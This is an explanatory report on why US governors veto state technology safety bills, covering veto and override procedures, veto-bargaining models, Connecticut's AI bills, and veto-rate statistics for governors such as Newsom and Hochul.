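# What predicts governors' vetoes of state technology safety bills

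## How does a governor's veto work, and what is a technology safety bill?

On November 20, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that the legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously and that both sponsors belonged to Hochul's party. Hochul called the bill too inflexible and possibly unconstitutional.

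A veto is a governor's refusal to approve a bill that the legislature has passed. All fifty governors have this power, though New York did not grant it until 1821 and North Carolina until 1996, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Most bills that reach a governor become law. But governors have vetoed several of the most ambitious state bills on artificial intelligence, privacy and driverless vehicles, many of which their own party had passed by a wide margin.

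### From passage to decision

Once both chambers have passed the same text, the legislature presents it to the governor, who can approve the bill, disapprove it, or do nothing, according to the Minnesota House's guide to the procedure. A signature makes the bill law. A veto returns it to the chamber where it began, along with the governor's written reasons, called a veto message. Wisconsin's constitution requires that chamber to record the objections in its official journal (Champagne and Kasper 2025, *The Veto Override Process in Wisconsin*).

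If a governor neither signs nor vetoes a bill while the legislature is in session, it becomes law in every state once the deadline passes. *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*, a table from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists that deadline as three days in Iowa, Minnesota and a few other states, ten in many, and sixty in Illinois. A governor who dislikes a bill but sees nothing to gain from a fight can therefore let it become law without signing it.

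Most governors get more time to act on a bill after the legislature adjourns, for instance thirty days in California and forty-five in Missouri. In thirteen of the states that LegiScan lists, a bill the governor doesn't act on during this period dies instead of becoming law, which is called a pocket veto. The count is approximate because LegiScan's table leaves out details such as Sundays and emergency clauses.

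According to a New York State Senate brochure for citizens, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill while the legislature is in session, and thirty days afterwards, when inaction amounts to a veto. In practice the governor decides when the ten days begin, because by long-standing informal agreement the governor requests bills in batches. Legislators pass 800 to 1,000 bills a year, most of them by early June. *The Bill Passed*, a report by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, describes the governor's staff using the interval to consult supporters and opponents. The staff usually take the simple bills first and leave the contentious ones for December.

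The accuracy-warning bill followed that route. The Assembly passed it on January 28 and the Senate on March 9, more than eight months before the veto, according to BillSponsor's tracking page, *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. It reached Hochul in a batch of 61 bills, of which she vetoed 21 and signed 40, according to Clark (2026), *Full list*. A gap that long gives a bill's opponents a second chance to stop it after the legislature has largely finished with it.

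The legal basis for New York's pocket veto is uncertain. The legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, and Reinvent Albany suspects that a literal reading of the state constitution would make every pocket veto since then invalid. The group found no record of legislators challenging these vetoes in court. By custom, the thirty-day rule applies to bills that reach the governor between December 22 and December 31.

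### Refusing part of a bill

Most governors have an item veto, which lets them strike individual items from a spending bill and sign the rest. The Book of the States' *The Governors* (2019) lists only six states without one. Because the item veto is a budget tool, it is of little use to a governor who objects to one duty in a bill that regulates companies.

The amendatory veto, which some states call a conditional veto, is more useful for that purpose. The governor sends the bill back with rewritten language, which the legislature can accept or reject. Pew's *Govs enjoy quirky veto power*, an older survey, counted eight governors with this power. Hawaii's legislature can reach a similar result by amending a vetoed bill to answer the governor's objections and passing it again by a simple majority, after which the governor has ten days to sign, according to the 2026 calendar of the Hawaii Legislative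 Reference Bureau.

New York's governor has no formal amendatory veto but gets much the same result by negotiating chapter amendments. The governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill, early the next year, that changes the first. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives an invented example in which the legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the bad press of a veto, so the governor signs it on condition that legislators raise the limit to $12,000. The $2,000 limit is the law until they do. These agreements have no legal force, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which one had fallen through.

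These amendments can make small corrections or replace most of a bill. In December 2025 Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, only after legislators accepted what City & State (2025) described as essentially a rewrite based on a California law. The rewrite removed a clause that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. WSHU (2025) reported that industry lobbyists had pressed for the clause's removal.

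The RAISE Act is officially a signed bill, so anyone who counts vetoes has to decide how to classify bills like it that were signed with negotiated changes. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) found 140 outright vetoes that year but 228 bills that Hochul had either vetoed or signed with negotiated changes. A study that codes bills only as "signed" or "vetoed" would count as approvals 88 bills that she found unacceptable as written. It would also make New York look friendlier to regulation than a state whose governor can't negotiate such changes and must veto a whole bill to change any of it.

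### Overrides

A legislature can override a veto by passing the bill again, which in most states takes a larger majority than the first vote did. Wisconsin's procedure is broadly typical. The chamber where the bill began votes first, by roll call, on whether to pass it despite the governor's objections. If that vote fails, the other chamber cannot take up the override. If two-thirds of the members present in each chamber vote yes, the bill becomes law as the legislature first passed it.

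As of June 2026, according to MultiState, overriding a veto took a simple majority in six states, three-fifths in seven and two-thirds in 37. The state-by-state table in *Inside the Legislative Process*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives the same totals for ordinary bills.

| Vote needed to override | States | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee, West Virginia |
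| Three-fifths | 7 | Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, North Carolina, Ohio, Rhode Island |
| Two-thirds | 37 | All others, including California, Colorado, New York, Texas and Virginia |

A few states require a different fraction for certain kinds of bill. Alaska, for example, requires three-quarters for tax and spending measures. States also differ in which members they count. By the NCSL table, 22 of the two-thirds states count all elected members, so an absent legislator in effect votes with the governor, while 15 count only members present. Under the second rule, the result can depend on who is recorded as present. In 1943 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld an override although fewer than two-thirds of the Assembly members in the chamber had voted for it. Several had agreed not to vote, to offset absent colleagues on the other side, and the Assembly's journal had listed those members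 as absent too.

In the six states where a simple majority can override a veto, the coalition that passed a bill can usually pass it again, so a veto is close to a request to reconsider. Kentucky's Republican legislators have overridden almost every veto by their Democratic governor, Andy Beshear. Elsewhere, legislators may have the votes to override and still not do it. NCSL's *At least half of legislatures set to have veto-proof majorities* calls a party "veto-proof" if its seats in both chambers exceed the override threshold, but cautions that such a party may never use its advantage. In New York, about sixty of the bills that Hochul vetoed in 2025 had passed unanimously, yet New York Focus told readers to expect no overrides and called them "unheard of in Albany". It attributed this to legislators going straight from the veto season into budget talks, where the governor has more bargaining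 power. Wisconsin's legislature last overrode a veto in 1985, and Champagne and Kasper call the governor's power there "practically invincible".

Timing also makes overrides harder. If a governor vetoes a bill after the legislature adjourns, legislators have to come back to vote on an override. In Hawaii in 2026, the governor had until July 15 to deliver a veto, and the legislature had to convene in special session by noon that day to override it. For most technology bills, the governor's decision is therefore the last one of the session, even when the bill passed by a wide margin.

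### What counts as a technology safety bill

A technology safety bill is a state bill that puts duties or limits on AI systems, personal data or driverless vehicles to prevent harm. Bills in these three areas usually have different sponsors and opponents.

AI bills regulate the companies that build AI systems or the people and firms that use them. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a modest example, would have required a conspicuous accuracy warning on an AI system's interface, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who did not get one.

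Privacy bills govern what companies may do with information about people. Another New York bill, which Hochul vetoed in December 2025, covered the health data of anyone physically present in the state. It would have required businesses to wait at least 24 hours before asking a person for consent to collect that data (Bloomberg Law, *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions*, 2025).

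The third family of bills sets rules for driverless cars and trucks on public roads. A common proposal would require a trained human operator aboard heavy autonomous trucks. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026), the issue has become more pressing as the trucks move from testing into commercial service, amid public wariness and some litigation.

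A technology bill counts as a safety bill only if its purpose is to prevent harm. In 2025 Hochul vetoed a ban on subscription fees for features already built into a car, such as heated seats. That bill does not count because it was about price.

Much technology safety regulation comes from the states because Congress has left it to them. As of December 2026, there is no comprehensive federal AI law. Members of Congress had grown more willing to regulate AI by September, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the November midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state rules, even if they made a federal standard more likely. Federal privacy statutes have long covered particular fields, such as medical records and children's websites, and left general consumer data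 largely to the states. In July, federal officials were still developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

A federal law could also displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one such proposal in the House of Representatives. Until such a law passes, a governor's veto can determine whether any binding rule exists for the state's residents.

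### The question at the governor's desk

A state has a trifecta when one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, as Democrats do in New York and California. It has divided government when the governor's party lacks control of at least one chamber, as in Kansas, which has a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. A lame duck is a governor who cannot or will not run for reelection. Virginia's governors are lame ducks from their first day because Virginia is the only state that bars governors from serving two terms in a row, according to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*.

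A private right of action lets people harmed by a violation sue the company directly. Without this provision, only officials could enforce the law. Companies tend to fight it hard because it exposes them to many potential plaintiffs instead of one attorney general. The accuracy-warning bill did not include a private right of action.

This report is about what makes a veto more likely once a bill has reached the governor. State legislators considered about 191,600 bills in the 2025–2026 sessions and sent fewer than 19,000 to governors, according to MultiState. A technology company that can stop a bill in committee doesn't need a veto, so governors see the bills that opponents have already failed to stop at least twice. The factors that predict a bill's failure in the legislature may therefore be poor predictors of a veto.

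Observers of technology vetoes usually suspect one of three causes. The industry may have a few large firms that can lobby the governor in person. The governor may be thinking of national office, and the donors and voters it requires. Or the bill may be too broad, too costly or too easy to challenge in court. The reasons Hochul gave in November 2026 concerned the bill's design, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had also lobbied against it, on constitutional grounds much like hers. One veto cannot show whether lobbying or the bill's design was the cause, so any attempt to separate them has to start by comparing many bills and many governors.

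## Why do legislatures pass bills that a governor then vetoes?

Comparing vetoes across many bills requires some idea of why legislatures pass bills that governors veto. The theory begins with the puzzle that legislators who know what the governor will sign have no reason to pass a bill the governor will refuse. Every bill takes hearings, negotiations and scarce floor time, and they could instead pass a weaker version or drop the subject.

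In what political scientists call veto bargaining, the legislature offers a bill that the governor can accept or refuse but cannot formally rewrite. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews a family of models that descend from work by Romer and Rosenthal in 1978. Most describe Congress and the president, but the logic applies to any executive with a veto, and Cameron and McCarty describe the fifty states as a largely unused source of evidence.

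### A scale from 0 to 10

In a simple example, a state can regulate AI products at any level from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules anyone proposes). Current law is at 2, the legislature wants 8, and the governor wants 4.5. Each judges a policy only by its distance from the level it prefers, and current law stays in place after a veto.

The governor has to choose between the bill and current law, which is 2.5 points below the governor's preferred level. Any bill less than 2.5 points above the preferred level is therefore an improvement. A bill at exactly 7 is as good as current law, so the limit is 7 if the governor signs in case of a tie. In general, the limit is 2*p* − *q*, where *p* is the governor's preferred level and *q* is current law. A stricter current law lowers the limit, so the same governor would accept a bill up to 9 in a state with no rules, but only up to 5 in a state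 whose law was already at 4.

A legislature that knows all this passes 7, and the governor signs. The veto power has still moved the outcome from 8 to 7, which is why Cameron and McCarty warn against judging the power by how often an executive uses it. They also report a proof by Primo that, with full information, the two sides would make the same offers and decisions even if they could bargain over the bill indefinitely. Explaining real vetoes therefore requires assuming either that the legislature doesn't know the governor's limit or that it wants something other than a new law.

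### Guessing the governor's limit

Suppose current law is at 2 and legislators believe that the governor wants 5.5. They expect the governor to sign anything up to 9, so they pass 8, which is exactly what they want. But the governor actually wants 4.5, which is 3.5 points from the bill and only 2.5 from current law, and vetoes it. Legislators learn that they guessed wrong. Next session they pass 7, and the governor signs it.

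Legislators can also knowingly risk a veto. Suppose they want 8, current law is at 2, and they aren't sure whether the governor wants 5.5 or 4.5. Either governor would sign a 7, which would leave legislators one point short of what they want. Only the governor who wants 5.5 would sign an 8, and a veto would leave legislators six points short. Passing 8 is the better choice if the chance that the governor wants 4.5 is below one in six. If legislators wanted 9, they would take the risk at any chance below two in seven. If they wanted 7 or less, they would have no reason to risk a veto. Vetoes therefore become more likely as the expected distance between legislature and governor grows, and a veto doesn't prove that legislators were foolish to pass the bill.

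The possibility of an override means that one more person's preferences matter. If an override takes two-thirds and legislators are ranked from the one who wants the least regulation to the one who wants the most, the decisive legislator is the one a third of the way up the ranking, because the others in favor can't reach two-thirds without that vote.

| Who decides | Preferred level | Accepts bills up to | Response to a bill at 8 |
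|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, as legislators imagine | 5.5 | 9 | Signs |
| Governor, in fact | 4.5 | 7 | Vetoes |
| Decisive legislator, first case | 4.8 | 7.6 | Sustains the veto |
| Decisive legislator, second case | 6 | 10 | Overrides the veto |

A governor who foresees the override in the last row gains nothing from a veto and may as well sign. In the third row, the decisive legislator, at 4.8, sustains the veto of a bill at 8 but would vote to override a veto of any bill up to 7.6. A legislature that knew this could pass a bill at 7.6 next session and ignore the governor's limit of 7. In a state such as New York, where overrides practically never happen, only the governor's limit matters.

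A legislature that can try again after a veto can take more risk with its first bill. If a vetoed bill has an even chance of returning, a veto does the legislature less harm on average, and passing 8 is worth the risk when the chance of a veto is below two in seven, instead of one in six. The governor can also exploit the second attempt. A governor who wants 5.5 prefers 8 to current law but likes 7 better, and may veto 8 to pass for the tougher type and get 7 a year later. On these numbers, the bluff is worthwhile if the bill is more likely than not to return. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reports that Congress has often repassed vetoed bills with changes, but mainly the most consequential ones. A veto usually ends lesser bills, which he attributes to the floor time needed to pass them again.

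A governor who expects several bills on one subject can use the first veto to influence the later ones. In McCarty's model of this, which the 2004 review covers, legislatures concede the most early in an executive's term, when a tough reputation can still influence years of later bills. The effect should be weak when one party controls both branches, since there is less disagreement to bargain over.

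### Passing a bill in order to get it vetoed

Legislators may also want the veto. In the example, a legislature that knows the limit is 7 can still pass 8 so that voters see the governor refuse a popular rule. Groseclose and McCarty modeled this blame-game veto by adding a voter who isn't sure whether the executive is moderate or extreme. To make the executive look extreme to the voter, the legislature gives up a law it could have enacted.

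Provoking a veto to make the executive look bad works only under certain conditions, according to Cameron and McCarty. Voters must be uncertain about the executive, or they would learn nothing from a veto. The executive must also care more about the policy than the legislature does, or the legislature would rather have the law. These blame-game vetoes should be more common in election years and when voters think the executive's views are close to their own, and the executive's popularity should drop afterwards. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings fell after major vetoes.

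Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* tests the two accounts against each other. If Congress passes a bill by mistake, observers should be unsure at the time whether the president will sign it, whereas they should expect a veto if Congress wants one. Gilmour read newspaper coverage from the day each bill passed in six Congresses that faced a president of the other party. Presidents vetoed 78 bills, excluding minor ones. Reporters had treated 30 of these vetoes as certain or expected, the president had threatened 17 more, and only 13 were in real doubt. The other 18 were surprises or involved bills that had passed with enough votes for an override.

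Gilmour judged that 28 of the 47 foreseeable vetoes were over issues that would help the majority in a campaign, such as the minimum wage, family leave and abortion. Legislators did not obviously want the other 19. Several of those were vetoes of spending bills from 1995 and 1996, when a new Republican majority seems to have overestimated its power to force them through. Legislators who pass a bill that is likely to be vetoed are therefore not always seeking the veto. Cameron, using a stricter standard, had counted only five clear blame-game vetoes between 1945 and 1992.

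According to Cameron, a bill passed to provoke a veto is typically prominent and goes to a president of the other party just before a presidential election, after a narrow party-line vote that leaves no realistic hope of an override. Many vetoed technology safety bills, by contrast, passed by wide margins and had sponsors from the governor's own party.

### Do veto rules change how legislators vote?

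If legislators anticipate vetoes, the rules for overriding them should affect how many votes they seek for a bill. Where an override takes two-thirds of the legislature, legislators who fear a veto can soften a bill until that many members prefer it to current law. They don't need the extra votes for an override where a simple majority is enough.

Researchers can't use the presidential veto to test whether veto rules affect how legislators vote, because its rules have hardly changed since 1789. McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan instead compared voting in North Carolina's legislature before and after the governor gained a veto in 1997, and winning majorities in 1999 and 2000 across states with different override rules. They found that both the existence of a veto and its strength affected how legislators voted.

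The differences between states are small. Among final votes that carried with 75 percent support or less, the winning side averaged 64.6 percent in states that require a supermajority to override and 63.8 percent in five states that require only a simple majority. The difference is in the expected direction, but the second average rests on only 313 votes. Among all votes with up to 95 percent support, the order reverses, with averages of 79.2 percent in the supermajority states and 80.2 percent in the simple-majority states. These raw averages don't separate the effect of the override rule from other differences between states. The North Carolina comparison avoids that problem but depends on one state, where other things may have changed in the same years.

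McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2016) found that governors whose preferences are extreme relative to the legislature's are more likely to meet their budget goals in states with a higher override threshold. A lopsided vote for a technology bill may therefore partly reflect concessions that legislators made to avoid a veto, so it is weak evidence that the governor has no objection.

### How a threat replaces a veto: Connecticut's SB 2

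A governor who announces an objection early enough can get a concession without a veto. In Matthews' model of veto threats, which Cameron and McCarty explain, the executive makes a speech before the legislature settles on a bill. Any governor can make such a speech, so legislators have to consider which governors would benefit from it. In the numerical example, a governor who wants 4.5 will threaten to veto a bill at 8. So will a governor who wants 5.5, who would sign a bill at 8 but would rather have 7. Legislators can infer from the threat only that the governor is not content with 8, but that can be enough for them to lower the bill to 7.

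Gilmour's evidence suggests that executives usually mean their veto threats. He found that only one of 86 important bills that became law in the same six Congresses had passed while a veto threat against it still stood. But this count would miss successful bluffs, because if Congress concedes and the president withdraws the threat before the final vote, the bill looks like one that the president supported.

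Recent AI legislation in Connecticut, where Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers, shows the process over three years. In 2024 Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, sponsored SB 2, which would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (unlawful bias in automated decisions, such as those on hiring and lending). Governor Ned Lamont thought the bill was premature and that the issue was better left to Congress or a group of states. He told Fortune (2024) that too heavy a burden would send AI startups to Georgia or Texas.

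The Senate passed the bill anyway on April 24, in a 24–12 party-line vote, two days after a proposed compromise failed to satisfy the governor. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), Lamont disliked making explicit veto threats, and House Speaker Matt Ritter could spare him from making one by never calling a vote. Ritter wanted an explicit threat first, saying, "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'" In May, Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that Lamont had said he would veto the bill and that it had failed. The last action listed in Plural Policy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the bill's placement on the House calendar the day after the Senate vote.

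Maroney brought SB 2 back in 2025 and dropped much of it on the night of the Senate vote. The revised text exempted health care and no longer mentioned algorithmic discrimination, according to the news site CT Mirror. It passed 32–4, with votes from seven of the eleven Republicans. Asked whether the changes would avert a veto, Maroney said only, "It would be my hope." He told Pluribus News that stronger support in the Senate might give the bill "more legs in the House".

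Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto again, and House Speaker Matt Ritter again declined to call the bill, as CT Mirror (2025) reported. Lamont's chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, argued that a state with one percent of the country's population should not be among the first to regulate AI. The Senate passed the bill with far more than the two-thirds needed for an override, but the House never voted on it, so it never reached Lamont.

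In 2026 Maroney tried a different bill, SB 5, which set rules for particular uses of AI and mostly avoided the general duties on businesses that had stopped the earlier versions. It also included parts of two bills that Lamont wanted, which covered children's use of social media and chatbots and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test new products. CT Mirror (2026) interpreted the additions as an attempt to win over the governor. The Senate passed SB 5 by 32–4, and the House passed it by 131–17 after Maroney and Lamont reached a deal. Lamont signed it on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026).

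The concessions in SB 5 were large. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that employers must tell applicants and workers when AI tools influence decisions about them, but do not have to audit the tools for bias or assess their risks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, must protect whistleblowers but do not have to publish safety plans or report incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce the hiring and chatbot rules.

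A single scale doesn't capture the whole deal. SB 5 had about forty sections and was roughly as broad as the bill that failed in 2025. Maroney accepted weaker duties, but he also offered Lamont laws he wanted on other subjects. Lamont may have changed his mind as well. By 2026 he was calling for state action because Washington had failed to act, the reverse of his position two years earlier. The sequence of events can't show how much of the result came from Maroney's concessions and how much from Lamont's change of position.

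Lamont vetoed none of Connecticut's AI regulation bills during three years of conflict over them. A count of vetoes would miss this dispute, which is a problem for anyone forecasting vetoes from past ones.

### Vetoes inside a trifecta

The blame game is a poor explanation for most vetoes in a trifecta, because legislators of the governor's party share a ballot line and donors with the governor, and a veto that makes the governor look extreme hurts them too. In Connecticut, Ritter's insistence on an explicit veto threat did put the responsibility on Lamont, but he seems to have been trying to keep the House from taking the blame, which didn't require a veto.

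A milder motive that fits better comes from a model by Magar, in which politicians gain from voting for a bill whatever happens to it. Legislators could then vote for a popular technology bill, leave the governor to deal with the industry's objections, and never attempt an override. That would explain why legislatures pass bills almost unanimously and then accept the veto. Cameron and McCarty doubt that voters would reward purely symbolic acts, but advocacy groups that track votes might.

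Uncertainty about the governor's limit is the explanation with the best direct support. When the Connecticut Senate passed its narrowed bill in 2025, neither the sponsor nor reporters knew whether Lamont would accept it. Under Gilmour's test, that is a sign of an honest miscalculation. New York's long gap between passage and decision creates even more uncertainty, because the governor may not have settled on a limit when the bill passes. Reading local coverage from the day of passage, as Gilmour did for Congress, would show how often legislators in other trifectas were surprised.

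A governor and legislators from the same party can still disagree on a particular subject. This may explain why MultiState found that six of the ten states with the highest veto rates in the 2025–2026 sessions were trifectas, even though, under this explanation, vetoes should be rarer where legislature and governor want similar things. In 2024, Lamont and the Republican senators both called Maroney's bill premature. On that question, the Democratic governor was closer to the twelve senators who voted no than to the 24 from his own party who voted yes.

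## Which governors veto most, and when?

Governors veto more bills when the other party controls the legislature. Political scientists have reported this since at least 1980, and veto bargaining theory predicts it. In MultiState's ranking of states by veto rate for the 2025–2026 sessions, three of the top four were Democratic trifectas (Colorado, California and New York). This conflicts with the pattern less than it seems to, mostly because the ranking is unreliable.

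### The office or the person

Researchers have explained presidential vetoes by factors specific to the president, such as personality, background and strategy, and by the president's situation, such as which party controls Congress and how close the next election is. Researchers who study governors have tested both kinds of explanation.

Wiggins found in *Executive Vetoes and Legislative Overrides in the American States* (1980) that governors used the veto more often under divided government. Herzik and Wiggins found in *Governors vs. Legislatures* (1989) that neither governors' backgrounds nor the institutions around them explained vetoes convincingly, and they urged researchers to look at the politics of each state instead.

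Klarner and Karch (2008) ran the broadest test in *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes*, which analyzed 48 states between 1971 and 2002. They found that vetoes varied with the governor's formal powers, the party alignment of the legislature and the electoral cycle. Governors vetoed more when an override took more votes and when the other party held the legislature. Personal traits explained little, except that former state legislators vetoed slightly fewer bills than other governors. They concluded that governors under similar institutional constraints behave similarly.

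If that is right, a forecaster should pay more attention to the calendar and the balance of seats in the legislature than to who the governor is. But the data end in 2002, and a total across all subjects counts a veto of a minor tax exemption the same as a veto of an ambitious regulatory bill.

Stronger formal powers could lead a governor to veto either less or more. In *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (2018), McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan found that legislatures conceded more on budgets in states with higher override thresholds in fiscal years 1987 to 2011, and a governor who gets more in advance should have less to veto. But a veto is more worth using when legislators can't override it. Klarner and Karch's result suggests that the second effect was stronger across all bills, though the first could still be stronger on a particular subject.

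Term limits for legislators also seem to matter. Baker and Hedge (2013), in *Term Limits and Legislative-Executive Conflict in the American States*, examined vetoes from 1989 to 2008 and found that states with stricter limits had fewer vetoes and that their legislatures were more likely to override them. Many observers had expected term limits, which more than twenty states adopted in the 1990s, to weaken legislatures against governors. California is an exception to both findings. It limited legislators' terms in 1990, but its governors have vetoed about one bill in six over the past four decades, and its legislature last overrode a veto in 1979.

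### Vetoes on a single subject

The best model for a study of technology vetoes is a 2021 study of death penalty bills by a political scientist at Linnaeus University in Sweden. It covers the 38 states that had the death penalty in 1999 and follows them to the end of 2018, when 30 still had it. The researcher collected every death penalty bill that a governor vetoed or that became law, including bills enacted over a veto.

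Each bill is one observation, and the enacted bills are the comparison group. This makes it possible to examine how vetoed bills differ from bills on the same subject that governors accepted. A count of vetoes per state would not allow this comparison.

Virginia's legislature often passes identical bills, so counting vetoes there took judgment. Governor Tim Kaine, a Democrat who opposed capital punishment, vetoed twelve death penalty bills between 2007 and 2009. The researcher counted identical bills vetoed in the same year as one, which reduced Kaine's total to seven. Anyone counting technology vetoes would need a similar rule for companion bills.

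Governors vetoed 7.8 percent of the restrictive bills, which aimed to limit or abolish the death penalty, and 5.2 percent of the supportive ones, which aimed to keep it or make it easier to use. Governors in eleven states vetoed restrictive bills. Only three governors vetoed supportive bills, and Kaine issued most of those vetoes.

The researcher then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They compared bills decided in the same year and did not treat bills from the same state as independent.

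| Factor | Expected effect on vetoes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Other party controls the whole legislature | More | More, and strongly |
| Last year before a term limit | More | More |
| More years in office | Fewer | Fewer |
| More professional legislature | Fewer | Fewer |
| Committee introduced the bill | Fewer | Fewer |
| Stronger veto power | More | Fewer |
| Governor subject to a term limit | More | Fewer |
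| Governor has a law degree | Fewer | More |
| Governor once served in the state legislature | Fewer | More |
| Governor is a woman | More | More, but weakly |

The first row supports Wiggins, and also Klarner and Karch, but several other rows do not. Governors who had been state legislators were more likely to veto these bills, whereas Klarner and Karch found them slightly less likely to veto bills in general. The results for former legislators and committee sponsorship were no longer statistically significant when the researcher used a method designed for rare events. The result for women is based on 12 female governors out of 104.

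The most surprising result is that governors with stronger veto powers vetoed fewer death penalty bills. The researcher suggests that the override threshold may not matter much on this subject. Another possibility is that legislatures made concessions in advance, as McGrath and colleagues found in budgets. The result may also come from the measure, which runs from 1, for a governor with an ordinary veto that a simple majority can override, to 5, for a governor who has an item veto and whose vetoes take a special majority to override. Part of this scale measures the item veto, which is little help against a sentencing bill and would be little more help against most AI bills.

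Republican governors were more likely than Democratic governors to veto bills restricting the death penalty. The party difference was less clear for bills supporting it. Democratic governors who disliked the death penalty, such as Jerry Brown of California and Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, often let those bills become law. A governor's known opinion on a subject therefore doesn't reliably predict how they will act on a bill about it.

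Not all of this applies to technology bills. The parties have held fairly stable positions on the death penalty, while the conflicts over AI in Connecticut and New York were among Democrats. The result for professional legislatures, whose members have more pay, staff and time, may not apply either. Some scholars expect these legislatures to face more vetoes because they write more complex bills. California and New York have two of the most professional legislatures in the country, and their governors veto heavily.

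### Early and late in a governor's term

There are reasons to expect vetoes both early and late. In *Veto Power and Legislation*, McCarty and Poole (1995) describe an early "honeymoon", when legislators concede the most, and expect more conflict later in the term. Cohen and Nice argued in a 1985 conference paper that governors veto more the longer they serve.

The death penalty bills show a different pattern. Governors were more likely to veto them when newly elected, less likely as the years passed, and more likely again in the last year before a term limit. *Why term limits may mean leaders are less likely to strike legislative deals* (2022), a research summary on a London School of Economics blog, offers a possible reason for the decline. It reports that executives act alone less often as they gain bargaining experience in office, and that term limits remove them when they are most willing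 and able to bargain. That research concerns unilateral action in general, but a governor who is good at bargaining should also need fewer vetoes.

A governor in the final year of office has less to lose with voters. Such a governor also has less to offer legislators, as California showed in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had often pressed last-minute demands on legislators at the end of a session, but the tactic failed in the last days of his final session, according to *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days* (Miller, 2026). A governor who can't get a bill changed before it passes must either sign or veto it.

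The statistical evidence for a final-year effect is thin. In the death penalty study, four of Kaine's seven vetoes came in 2009, his last full year, so he contributes a good deal to the pattern. The study also counts only a governor's last year as a lame-duck year. Virginia's ban on consecutive terms would justify counting the whole term, which would make all seven of Kaine's vetoes lame-duck vetoes.

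Recent cases don't settle whether term-limited governors veto more bills after their final session. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) reported that Polis, who was term-limited, vetoed 12 bills after his final session in 2026. That was the most in his eight years as governor, but only one more than his previous record, set the year before.

Newsom's record is longer. *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered* (Micheli, 2025) lists how many bills he received and vetoed in each of his first seven years, and the rates below are calculated from those counts.

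| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoes | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| Total | 6,641 | 931 | 14.0% |

The highest rate was in Newsom's first year, which fits the death penalty results. The lowest was in 2021, when he faced a recall election, though the pandemic also disrupted the legislature's work around then. The rate did not rise or fall steadily in the years between. In 2026 legislators left him 1,160 bills to decide by September 30, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). At his 2025 rate he would have vetoed about 155 of them, so a final-year effect would appear as a total well above that.

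Veto rates also vary with the time of year. After the legislature adjourned in 2024, Newsom vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on, or about 18 percent (CalMatters, 2024). His total for the year was 189, so he vetoed only six of the 200 or so bills he had decided earlier. In New York, where governors also leave contentious bills until late, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed 34 percent of the November 2026 batch that included the accuracy-warning bill. A rate from a late batch will therefore make a governor look more hostile to legislation than a rate for the whole year.

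### A veto rate needs the right denominator

The veto rate should be the number of vetoes divided by the number of bills sent to the governor. Some published rates divide by the number of bills introduced instead, which mixes the governor's decisions with the legislature's.

California's veto rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from bills introduced or bills sent to the governor. Legislators there introduced 2,397 bills in 2025 and sent 917 to Newsom, according to the news site California Globe. He vetoed 123, which is 13.4 percent of the bills he received but only 5.1 percent of those introduced. Using introductions also exaggerates the decline in his veto rate. Measured that way, the rate fell from 8.8 percent in 2024 to 5.1 percent in 2025, mostly because legislators sent him fewer bills. As a share of the bills he received, his vetoes fell only from 15.7 to 13.4 percent.

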